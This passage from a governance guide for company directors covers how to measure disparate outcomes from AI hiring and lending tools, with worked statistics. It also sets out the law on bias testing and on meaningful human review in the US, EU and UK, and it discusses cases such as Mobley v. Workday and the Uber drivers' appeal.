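| How many people objected last year, and how many got a different outcome in time? | Counts for each system, with how long each case took | "We get very few complaints" |

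Directors can learn little from a low number of complaints if the company never told people that software was involved. They can ask to see the letter or message the company sends to people it refuses, and check whether it includes a reason and a way to object.

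## Measuring whether outcomes differ between protected groups

A rejected applicant can't tell whether an AI system treats her group differently, even if she gets a clear reason, because she sees only her own result. The company has everyone's results and can compare them across groups, starting with the systems that can cause the most serious harm. The arithmetic is simple, but the company needs to know which group each person belongs to, and many companies don't have that information.

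### How correlated data disadvantages a group

Outcomes can differ between protected groups even when a supplier truthfully says that its software never receives anyone's race, sex or age, because qualifications and work histories often correlate with those characteristics. Workday, the defendant in a closely watched US lawsuit over AI hiring tools, says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

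Suppose a hiring tool has learned from old personnel files that people with a gap in their employment tend to leave sooner, so it lowers their scores. Of 1,000 men who apply, 100 have a gap. Of 1,000 women, 400 do, mostly because they took time off to look after children. The tool passes 30% of applicants without a gap and 5% of applicants with one:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no gap | 270 of 900 | 180 of 600 |
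| Passed, with a gap | 5 of 100 | 20 of 400 |
| Passed in total | 275 (27.5%) | 200 (20%) |

A man and a woman with the same work history get the same score, yet women pass at less than three-quarters of the rate for men. Deleting the field for employment gaps might not help much, because the tool could learn nearly the same pattern from the dates of each job.

The correlation alone doesn't make the input unlawful, since a gap may predict who leaves. But until the company measures the effect, it can't judge whether the input is worth keeping, or whether another would predict as well and exclude fewer women.

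### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio is the rate of favourable outcomes for one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. US federal agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule" for employee selection in 1978, generally treating a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, so an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a discrimination case, and one with a ratio of 0.7 may be able to justify the difference.

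Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 180 and 80 of them:

1. The selection rates are 180/600 = 30% for group A and 80/400 = 20% for group B.
2. The adverse impact ratio is 20/30 = 0.67, which is below 0.8.
3. The tool advanced 260 of the 1,000 applicants, or 26%. If both groups really had that chance, luck alone would still produce some difference between their rates, with a standard error of √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/600 + 1/400)), or about 0.028.
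4. The actual difference is 0.10. Dividing it by 0.028 gives a z-score of about 3.5.

Statisticians commonly treat a gap with a z-score above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups were equally likely to advance, a gap at least this large would appear about four times in 10,000. At group A's rate, the tool would have advanced 120 applicants from group B, 40 more than it did.

The ratio can also mislead when nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome. An insurer that pays 98% of one group's claims and 90% of another's has a comfortable ratio of 0.92, but it refuses the second group's claims five times as often. A report to the board should therefore give the rates for both outcomes as well as the ratio.

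### Small numbers, stages and sites

If a tool advances 3 of 10 applicants from group A and 2 of 10 from group B, the ratio is again 0.67, but the z-score is only 0.5. Advancing one more applicant from group B would raise the ratio to 1. A company with few applicants can combine several hiring rounds if the tool and the cut-off stayed the same.

Very large applicant pools cause the opposite problem. If 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women advance, the z-score is 2.8 although the ratio is 0.96. The gap is probably real, but much smaller than the one in the worked example. Directors need both the ratio and the z-score because the z-score depends heavily on the number of applicants.

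A company can also pass overall and fail at one stage. Suppose the employer in the worked example interviews everyone whom the tool advances:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the tool | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Hired after an interview | 36 of 180 (20%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | Group B does better |
| Hired, out of all applicants | 36 of 600 (6%) | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | 0.92 |

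The final ratio looks fine, partly because the interviewers favoured the group that the tool had disadvantaged. The company shouldn't expect the interviewers to offset the tool every year, because biased advice can sway people.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test, and 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The agency then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates, and argued that this excused the unequal pass rates. The Court disagreed because the law protects individuals, and the candidates who failed gained nothing from other people's promotions.

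Company-wide totals can hide disparities at individual sites. Suppose one warehouse advances 30% of applicants from group A and 15% from group B, while another advances 30% from group A and 45% from group B. If group B's applicants divide equally between the two, both groups advance at 30% overall. A company can also advance both groups at the same rate at every site and still fail a company-wide comparison, because group B mostly applies where competition is toughest.

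Broad categories can also hide disparities. Sellers cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out particular groups. A company that compares men with women, and then Black with white applicants, could miss a problem that affects only Black women.

### Why no system can pass every fairness test

A system can fail the four-fifths rule badly even when its scores are equally accurate for every group. Management may cite that equal accuracy to defend the system.

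Take a lender whose model gives each applicant a high or a low score. In both groups, 90% of people with high scores would repay a loan, and 30% of people with low scores would. The lender approves everyone with a high score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, approved | 800, of whom 720 would repay | 400, of whom 360 would repay |
| Low score, refused | 200, of whom 60 would repay | 600, of whom 180 would repay |
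| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 60 of 780 (8%) | 180 of 540 (33%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups. But the lender approves group B half as often, and a reliable borrower in group B is about four times as likely to be refused as one in group A.

The lender could equalise the approval rates by accepting another 400 low-scoring people from group B. Only 480 of group B's 800 borrowers, or 60%, would then repay, compared with 90% in group A. Many of the additional borrowers would have debts they couldn't pay.

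The conflict arises because the share of people who would repay, called the base rate, is 78% in group A and 54% in group B. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, published proofs that when base rates differ, scores generally can't be equally accurate for both groups and also produce equal error rates. A model that made no errors would still approve 78% of group A and 54% of group B.

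Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice should depend on the harm. For a fraud detector, the most important measure is probably the share of innocent people in each group that it flags. US employment law usually starts with selection rates. Management should tell the board which measure it chose and which groups do worse under it.

Different base rates don't automatically justify different outcomes, because the company's own behaviour may have helped create the difference in base rates. A lender that charges one group higher interest will probably see more defaults in that group. It also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

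### Data the company does not have

Employers often know applicants' sex but not their ethnicity or whether they have a disability. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, with exceptions such as mortgages. A company can make up for this missing data in several imperfect ways.

The most direct way to find out which protected groups people belong to is to ask them, tell them why, and keep the answers away from whoever makes the decision. The employer in the worked example should ask on the application form, because rejected applicants are less likely to reply to a survey sent after they hear the result. If it waited until then, and 75% of the successful applicants but only 30% of the others answered, the ratio of the groups' success rates would be 0.74 among those who replied, instead of 0.67 among all applicants.

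A company can also estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses, as US regulators have done in lending cases. These estimates are often wrong about individuals but can reveal a pattern across thousands of people. Another method is to submit the same CV twice with different names and see whether the score changes. This would detect a tool that reacts to names, but not the tool that penalised employment gaps, because both CVs have the same work history.

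In the EU, the GDPR tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an employer can usually compare men with women under the ordinary rules. For the special categories, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems may now exceptionally process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. So may deployers, and providers of other AI systems, if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

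- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
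- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition means an employer can't simply send its applicants' ethnicity to the software supplier for testing, and it should take legal advice before giving an outside auditor access. The deletion rule makes it harder to follow a system over several years, so the company should keep the totals for each group after it deletes the individual records.

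Article 4a took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It doesn't require deployers to test for bias, or applicants to disclose anything. But a manager who tells the board that data protection law forbids testing should now have to explain which of the six conditions the company can't meet.

### US law after the federal changes of 2025 and 2026

Under the US legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. A claim under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, has traditionally had three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory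 alternative exists.

The federal government has largely stopped supporting such claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

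The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's Title VII guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the three limits that the office proposed:

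- Courts should presume that a practice is related to the job, so that only irrational or arbitrary practices create liability.
- Plaintiffs should have to show that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity.
- They should also have to identify an alternative that is less problematic and serves the employer equally well.

Under these limits, the employer with a ratio of 0.67 could probably defend its tool just by showing some plausible connection to the job. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still sue. Employers will no doubt cite the opinion in those cases, and it isn't yet clear how judges will respond.

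States and cities also have their own rules, several of which Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, summarises:

| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect |
| Connecticut | Since October 2026, employers can't defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI; the state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account |
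| New York City | Employers that use automated hiring tools need an independent bias audit every year |
| Colorado | From January 2027, the state's existing discrimination laws expressly cover automated decisions, with liability divided between developer and deployer by fault |

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found that New York City had enforced its audit law ineffectively, with misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Colorado's new act drops an earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. But companies there can't use a clause in a supplier's contract to escape liability for violations.

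### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing.

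The federal court in San Francisco rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. In July 2024 it accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains the court's comparison with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. Workday's tools allegedly do more, rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

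In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join Mobley's age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Whether they can rely on disparate impact is disputed. Two federal appeals courts, neither of which covers California, have held that the age discrimination law allows such claims only by employees, not applicants. By April 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether an appeals court should review the issue immediately, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

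In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of an expanded complaint against Workday proceed. She allowed people who live and applied outside California to sue under the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that she also allowed a claim that the software infers disability from signs such as employment gaps and medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

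The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the group of applicants suing over age discrimination. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday's filings show how much depends on data. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports three of its arguments:

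- Nothing shows that the AI scored most of the 15,000 people.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages.
- Applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not AI was involved. Workday's customers received 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million job offers, roughly one offer for every 13 applications. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employer before and after it turned the feature on.

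Employers are best placed to run that test. In May and July 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, partly because Workday's contracts give customers ownership of it. Workday can also keep its own bias tests of one disputed feature confidential. Employers that use the software therefore shouldn't expect Workday to provide evidence that their hiring is fair.

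### The settlement with Earnest Operations

Massachusetts reached a result much faster, under laws that don't mention AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that the models influenced who got a loan and its terms and price.

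One disputed input was the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. A graduate with a perfect payment record could get a lower score because other people from her college had defaulted. If Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, the lender disadvantages them without knowing anyone's race.

Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025) reports that the attorney general also objected to a "Knock-Out Rule" that automatically refused applications based on immigration status. The settlement took the place of a court order, so no judge ruled on the allegations. Metrey's *No AI Law?* (2025) says the settlement imposes sweeping reforms on how Earnest uses AI in underwriting.

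We can only infer what a director's questions would have revealed. A request for every rule that refuses applicants automatically would very probably have exposed the Knock-Out Rule, since somebody had written it down. A list of inputs would have included the default rate, but a director might not have recognised it as a problem without approval rates for each group.

### Whether testing creates evidence against the company

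Some lawyers advise companies not to test, because a plaintiff may obtain the results. The worry is reasonable, since a report showing a ratio of 0.67 could help a plaintiff. In Delaware, the report could also become the red flag in an oversight claim if directors knowingly ignore it. Missing data can sometimes help a defendant, as in *Mobley*, where the plaintiffs' lack of age data has given Workday an argument.

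This protection is unreliable, though, because where a company already records sex or age, a plaintiff's expert can calculate the ratio from the same files. The harm also grows while nobody measures it. At 40 people a round, the employer in the worked example would, rightly or wrongly, have to account for 480 missing candidates after twelve rounds.

A company can reduce the legal risk by having its lawyers direct the first tests. Workday's tests stayed confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. But a company usually can't keep a test secret and also use it as a defence. In Connecticut, regulators may count testing in an employer's favour, but the employer would have to show them the results.

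Correcting a gap can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had scored well enough. Federal law also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. Removing a weak input or changing the tool for all future applicants is safer than altering results after seeing who passed.

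The case for testing is strongest if management decides beforehand who will investigate a low ratio and by what date. A company that does not intend to act on the results may well be legally safer without them, but its directors should recognise that they are then choosing not to find out whether outcomes differ between protected groups.

### Questions for directors

| Question | Evidence in a sound answer | Signs of an evasive answer |
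|---|---|---|
| How many people from each group pass each stage, at each site? | Counts, rates, ratios and z-scores, with small samples marked | "We pass the four-fifths rule overall" |
| Which input contributes most to the gap, and could we do without it? | A rerun without that input, showing the change in the gap and in accuracy | "The model doesn't use race or sex" |
| Which groups can't we measure? | A list, with response rates and a plan to get better data | "Data protection law doesn't allow it" |
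| Which measure of fairness did we choose, and who does worse under it? | The measure, the reasons for it, and error rates for each group | "The model is equally accurate for everyone" |
| Which AI features have we turned on in our suppliers' software? | A dated list, with the settings and who chose them | "The supplier tests for bias" |
| What did we change after the last test? | The change, its date and the results of a new test | "Our lawyers have the report" |

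## What the law counts as meaningful human review

If an employer's hiring tool advances fewer women, having a person review every rejection would not excuse any unlawful discrimination. It can mean that the rules on automated decisions don't apply, but only if the person really considers each case. A recruiter who just clicks through a list of scores can leave the employer worse off than openly automating the decision would, because an employer that believes a person is deciding won't give rejected applicants the rights that come with an automated decision.

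### Review before a decision and review after it

In the EU, the UK and California, special rules for automated decisions apply or not depending on what a person does before the decision takes effect. A lender's refusals fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a loan officer really decides each application. If the officer just passes on an automated credit score, Article 22 covers the refusals and, after *SCHUFA*, can also cover the score itself.

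Colorado's law lets a refused applicant ask a person to reconsider the decision. EU and UK law also give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision. A company that doesn't carry out a real review before deciding may therefore have to provide one afterwards.

A decision that software makes alone is solely automated even if the person affected can appeal to a human, though managers sometimes cite the appeals process as proof of human review. If software refuses 2,000 people and 40 of them appeal to a person, the company has still made 2,000 solely automated decisions.

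| Law | What the reviewer needs or does | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Has the authority and competence to change the decision, and considers all relevant data | Without this, the decision is solely automated and needs a legal exception |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Is meaningfully involved in taking the decision | Without this, the organisation must apply four safeguards |
| California's privacy rules | Understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | Without this, rules on notice, access and opting out apply |
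| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Has authority, training and information, considers primary evidence, and doesn't default to the output | People can request this review after an adverse outcome |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Has competence, training, authority and support, and a system that a person can understand, override and stop | Every high-risk system needs this oversight |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Has competence, training, the authority to override, and protection from punishment for using it | A person must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account |

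### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

The GDPR doesn't define "solely". Europe's data protection authorities explained the word in guidelines revised in 2018, and warned companies not to fabricate human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The authorities also expect a company to record in its data protection impact assessment how much people are involved and at what stage, and a director can ask to see that entry.

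The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal. Uber had deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud, which cut them off from work through the app. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity. It said staff on a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and two of them had to agree before an account was deactivated. In 2021 a lower court had accepted that people made these decisions.

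The appeal judges disagreed and found that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its staff had, and nobody had given the drivers a hearing. Because the decisions were automated, Uber owed the drivers an explanation of the logic behind them.

Uber lost largely because it couldn't prove that its staff had done enough. It required two people to agree, but two reviewers add little if both rely on the same alert. A company in this position needs records of who reviewed the case, what they knew about that kind of fraud, what they looked at, and whether they heard the driver's side. A director who had asked Uber for one complete case file and the reviewers' training records would probably have seen how little the company could prove, though we can only infer this.

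### The UK's Article 22A

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

The same reform made automation easier. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A British employer can now usually let software reject applicants without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as it applies four safeguards. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and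 contest the outcome. Wiggin notes that strict rules still limit automated decisions that use special category data, such as health records.

The ICO has so far interpreted the new law only in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which it published on March 31 for a consultation that closed on May 29 (ICO (2026)). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The ICO will also use the guidance to develop a statutory code of practice, so companies that follow the draft will probably need to check their procedures again.

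### What the UK regulator found among recruiters

On the day it published the draft, the ICO also reported on automated recruitment. It had spoken with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed a person was meaningfully involved. The ICO concludes in *Meaningful human involvement* that these employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

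The tools commonly produced a "fit" score from written applications and skills tests. Recruiters had set the weights for qualities such as being adaptable or resourceful. Employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand, and argued that this made the review meaningful.

But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers. Managers rubber-stamped these candidates' scores or, in some cases, didn't intervene at all.

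The ICO illustrates this with a manager who can see each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person with access to all the answers made them.

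Suppose 1,000 people apply to this employer, and the tool marks 150 green, 250 amber and 600 red. The employer has made 600 solely automated rejections, although its policy describes the process as fully reviewed. If the manager rejected any amber candidates without reading their answers, those rejections were probably solely automated too. A director who asked for the training materials would not have found the problem, because the materials were sound and the manager had stopped following them.

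In a contrasting example, a tool also ranks the candidates, but a recruiter who has other information, such as CVs, reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers before deciding about each person. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It does not count the work of specialists who design and configure a scoring model, because they finish before anyone applies and can't change the outcome for a particular candidate.

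Employers might object that nobody needs ten minutes to reject a van driver who has no driving licence. The ICO acknowledges that some employers use algorithms to filter on specific criteria set in advance, but it sets no minimum time for a review. The most sensible reading is that speed alone doesn't determine whether a review is meaningful. A manager who takes three seconds to see that the licence is missing has considered the relevant fact, while one who sees only a red rating has considered only the tool's output.

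Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, and the report is a regulator's view rather than a court ruling. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Those employers may be in a better legal position than the ones that claimed to review everyone, if they also apply the safeguards.

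### California and Colorado

Under California's three-part test, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The recruiter who cleared 3,400 rejections in two hours might understand the scores and have the authority to reverse them, but she would still fail the second part because her screen showed only a name and a score.

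If the human review doesn't meet the legal standard, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies when the business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the output and consider what the person submits.

The Colorado General Assembly wrote a more detailed definition. The company designates a reviewer with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who must also meet four conditions:

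- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available.
- The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer does not default to the system's output.
- The reviewer has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The act doesn't define "primary evidence". It probably means the applicant's CV or the patient's bill rather than the tool's summary, since a reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice what the tool left out. The third condition concerns how the reviewer behaves, so a certificate or job description can't prove it.

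Colorado's right to human review is weaker than its definition suggests. A company must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and one that turns down thousands of people might argue that reviewing every decision would cost too much. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on this by January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the right, and until 2030 companies will often get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit.

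The act also requires developers to give their customers instructions for meaningful human review where it applies. A director can ask whether the company has received these instructions and whether its reviewers have read them.

### The AI Act and platform work

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly covers how providers design high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversee the system. For the uses listed in Annex III, these duties begin in December 2027.

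Neither article generally requires a person to judge each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. An employer could therefore comply with Article 14 by having a trained person monitor its CV tool with the power to stop it, and still be making decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR. Directors told that a system has "AI Act-compliant oversight" should ask separately whether anyone considers individual cases.

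The Platform Work Directive goes further for companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and it protects self-employed workers as well as employees. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned written reply.

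The directive also bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining human overseers for overriding an automated decision. Without this protection, formal authority to override may not be enough, because a reviewer who expects a reprimand for every reversal will soon stop reversing decisions.

Future disputes may resemble the one over Uber's risk team, because a platform can have an employee click "deactivate" and claim that a human made the decision. The directive doesn't say how closely that employee must examine the case, so courts will probably have to decide again whether the employee's role was more than symbolic.

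### Making review real or admitting automation

According to the ICO, employers can lawfully either have a person meaningfully consider every candidate or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the safeguards to those decisions.

For the employer with 3,400 rejections, giving each one five minutes of real attention would take about 283 hours, or seven weeks of one recruiter's time. If the employer instead admits that the tool rejects people, it must inform all 3,400 of them and deal with their requests. If 3% ask for a person to review their case, and each case takes half an hour, those reviews would take 51 hours.

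The cheaper arrangement protects fewer people because it helps an applicant only if she reads the notice, suspects a mistake and is willing to argue with an employer that has already rejected her. Real review can correct a mistake before she learns the outcome, but it is worth seven weeks of work only if the recruiter is good at spotting the tool's errors.

An employer can also divide the cases. With the safeguards in place, software might reject applicants who lack a required licence, while recruiters read all the other applications. The employer could also close a vacancy after 500 applications so that its recruiters have time to read every one. The decision register should then record which cases get real review and which are automated.

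Not every organisation has this choice, because the law limits automation more tightly in some places:

| Where | Can an organisation openly automate a refusal? |
|---|---|
| UK | Usually, with the four safeguards; stricter limits apply to special category data |
| EU | Only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent |
| EU platform work | Not if the decision restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account |
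| California | Yes, with notice and, in most cases, an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
| Colorado | Yes, with notice and, where commercially reasonable, human review afterwards |

Employers in the EU may find it hard to qualify for an exception. Applicants who want the job can hardly refuse consent. The 2018 guidelines also interpret "necessary" narrowly. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, but an employer with 300 would struggle to rely on that example.

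Nominal review is the worst available arrangement because the employer pays for the recruiter's time, but the law still treats the decisions as automated and rejected applicants receive none of the safeguards. In the EU, fines for violating Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An employer that discovers that its review is nominal should also consider the applicants it has already rejected, since correcting the process will not help them.

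### The EU proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The proposal would instead state that companies may make such decisions if one of the same exceptions applies. It would also establish that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The second change would matter more to a lender, because a customer could no longer defeat the contract exception just by showing that a loan officer was available.

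The member states resisted the new structure in the Council of the EU. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of that structure from an early compromise text. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept the prohibition and the right. The compromise moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept this approach, along with a line from the Commission's proposal that a company with several equally effective automated options should use the least intrusive one.

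The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* notes that talks with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has its own position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Parliament planned to reach one in February. That date now looks doubtful because a split in the largest political group has paused Parliament's negotiations, as the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported in December.

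Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now. Neither the Commission's wording nor the May draft would redefine "solely", so under either version a European company would still have to show that its reviewers really decide.

### Questions for directors

The legal tests share five elements: competence, information, authority, timing and actual consideration. A director can ask for evidence of each, then ask which decisions the organisation admits are automated.

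| Element | Question | Evidence in a sound answer | Signs of an evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | What do our reviewers know about the mistakes this tool makes? | Training that uses real errors, and a record of who completed it | "All our reviewers are experienced" |
| Information | What does a reviewer see before deciding? | The screen for a real case, including the original documents | "They can open the full file if they want to" |
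| Authority | What happens to a reviewer who overturns an output? | Recent reversals that needed no manager's approval, and targets that don't penalise them | "Anyone can override it" |
| Timing | Does the review take place before the person loses anything? | Dated records of the output, the review and its effect | "People can always appeal" |
| Consideration | How many low-scoring people's documents did someone read last month? | Counts for each score band, compared with the number refused | "Our policy requires a review of every case" |
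| Admitted automation | Which decisions do we treat as solely automated, and what do we tell the people affected? | A list with the legal basis for each, a sample letter, and the number of requests for human intervention | "We don't make automated decisions" |

Most of the employers the ICO spoke to could have given the last answer sincerely. A director who hears it can ask for the documents of ten people with low scores, and for any evidence that somebody read them before the refusals went out.

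## What experiments show about human reviewers

A recruiter can read every applicant's documents before the refusals go out and still repeat the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested how often this happens by deliberately giving people biased or wrong advice. In some experiments, people followed nearly all of it. But workers in two real organisations corrected much of what their systems got wrong.

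### Recruiters and bankers with discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

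A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, so the warning made little difference. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also biased them against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

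Yet even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

A small influence can matter when an organisation makes many decisions. Suppose reviewers fill 1,000 jobs, choosing between one man and one woman each time, and would pick equal numbers of men and women without a tool. If a tool recommends the man every time and the reviewers agree with it in 55% of cases, they pick 550 men and 450 women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.82. A manager could truthfully report that the reviewers rejected the tool's advice in 45% of cases, even though its influence led them to hire 50 fewer women.

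### The University of Washington experiment

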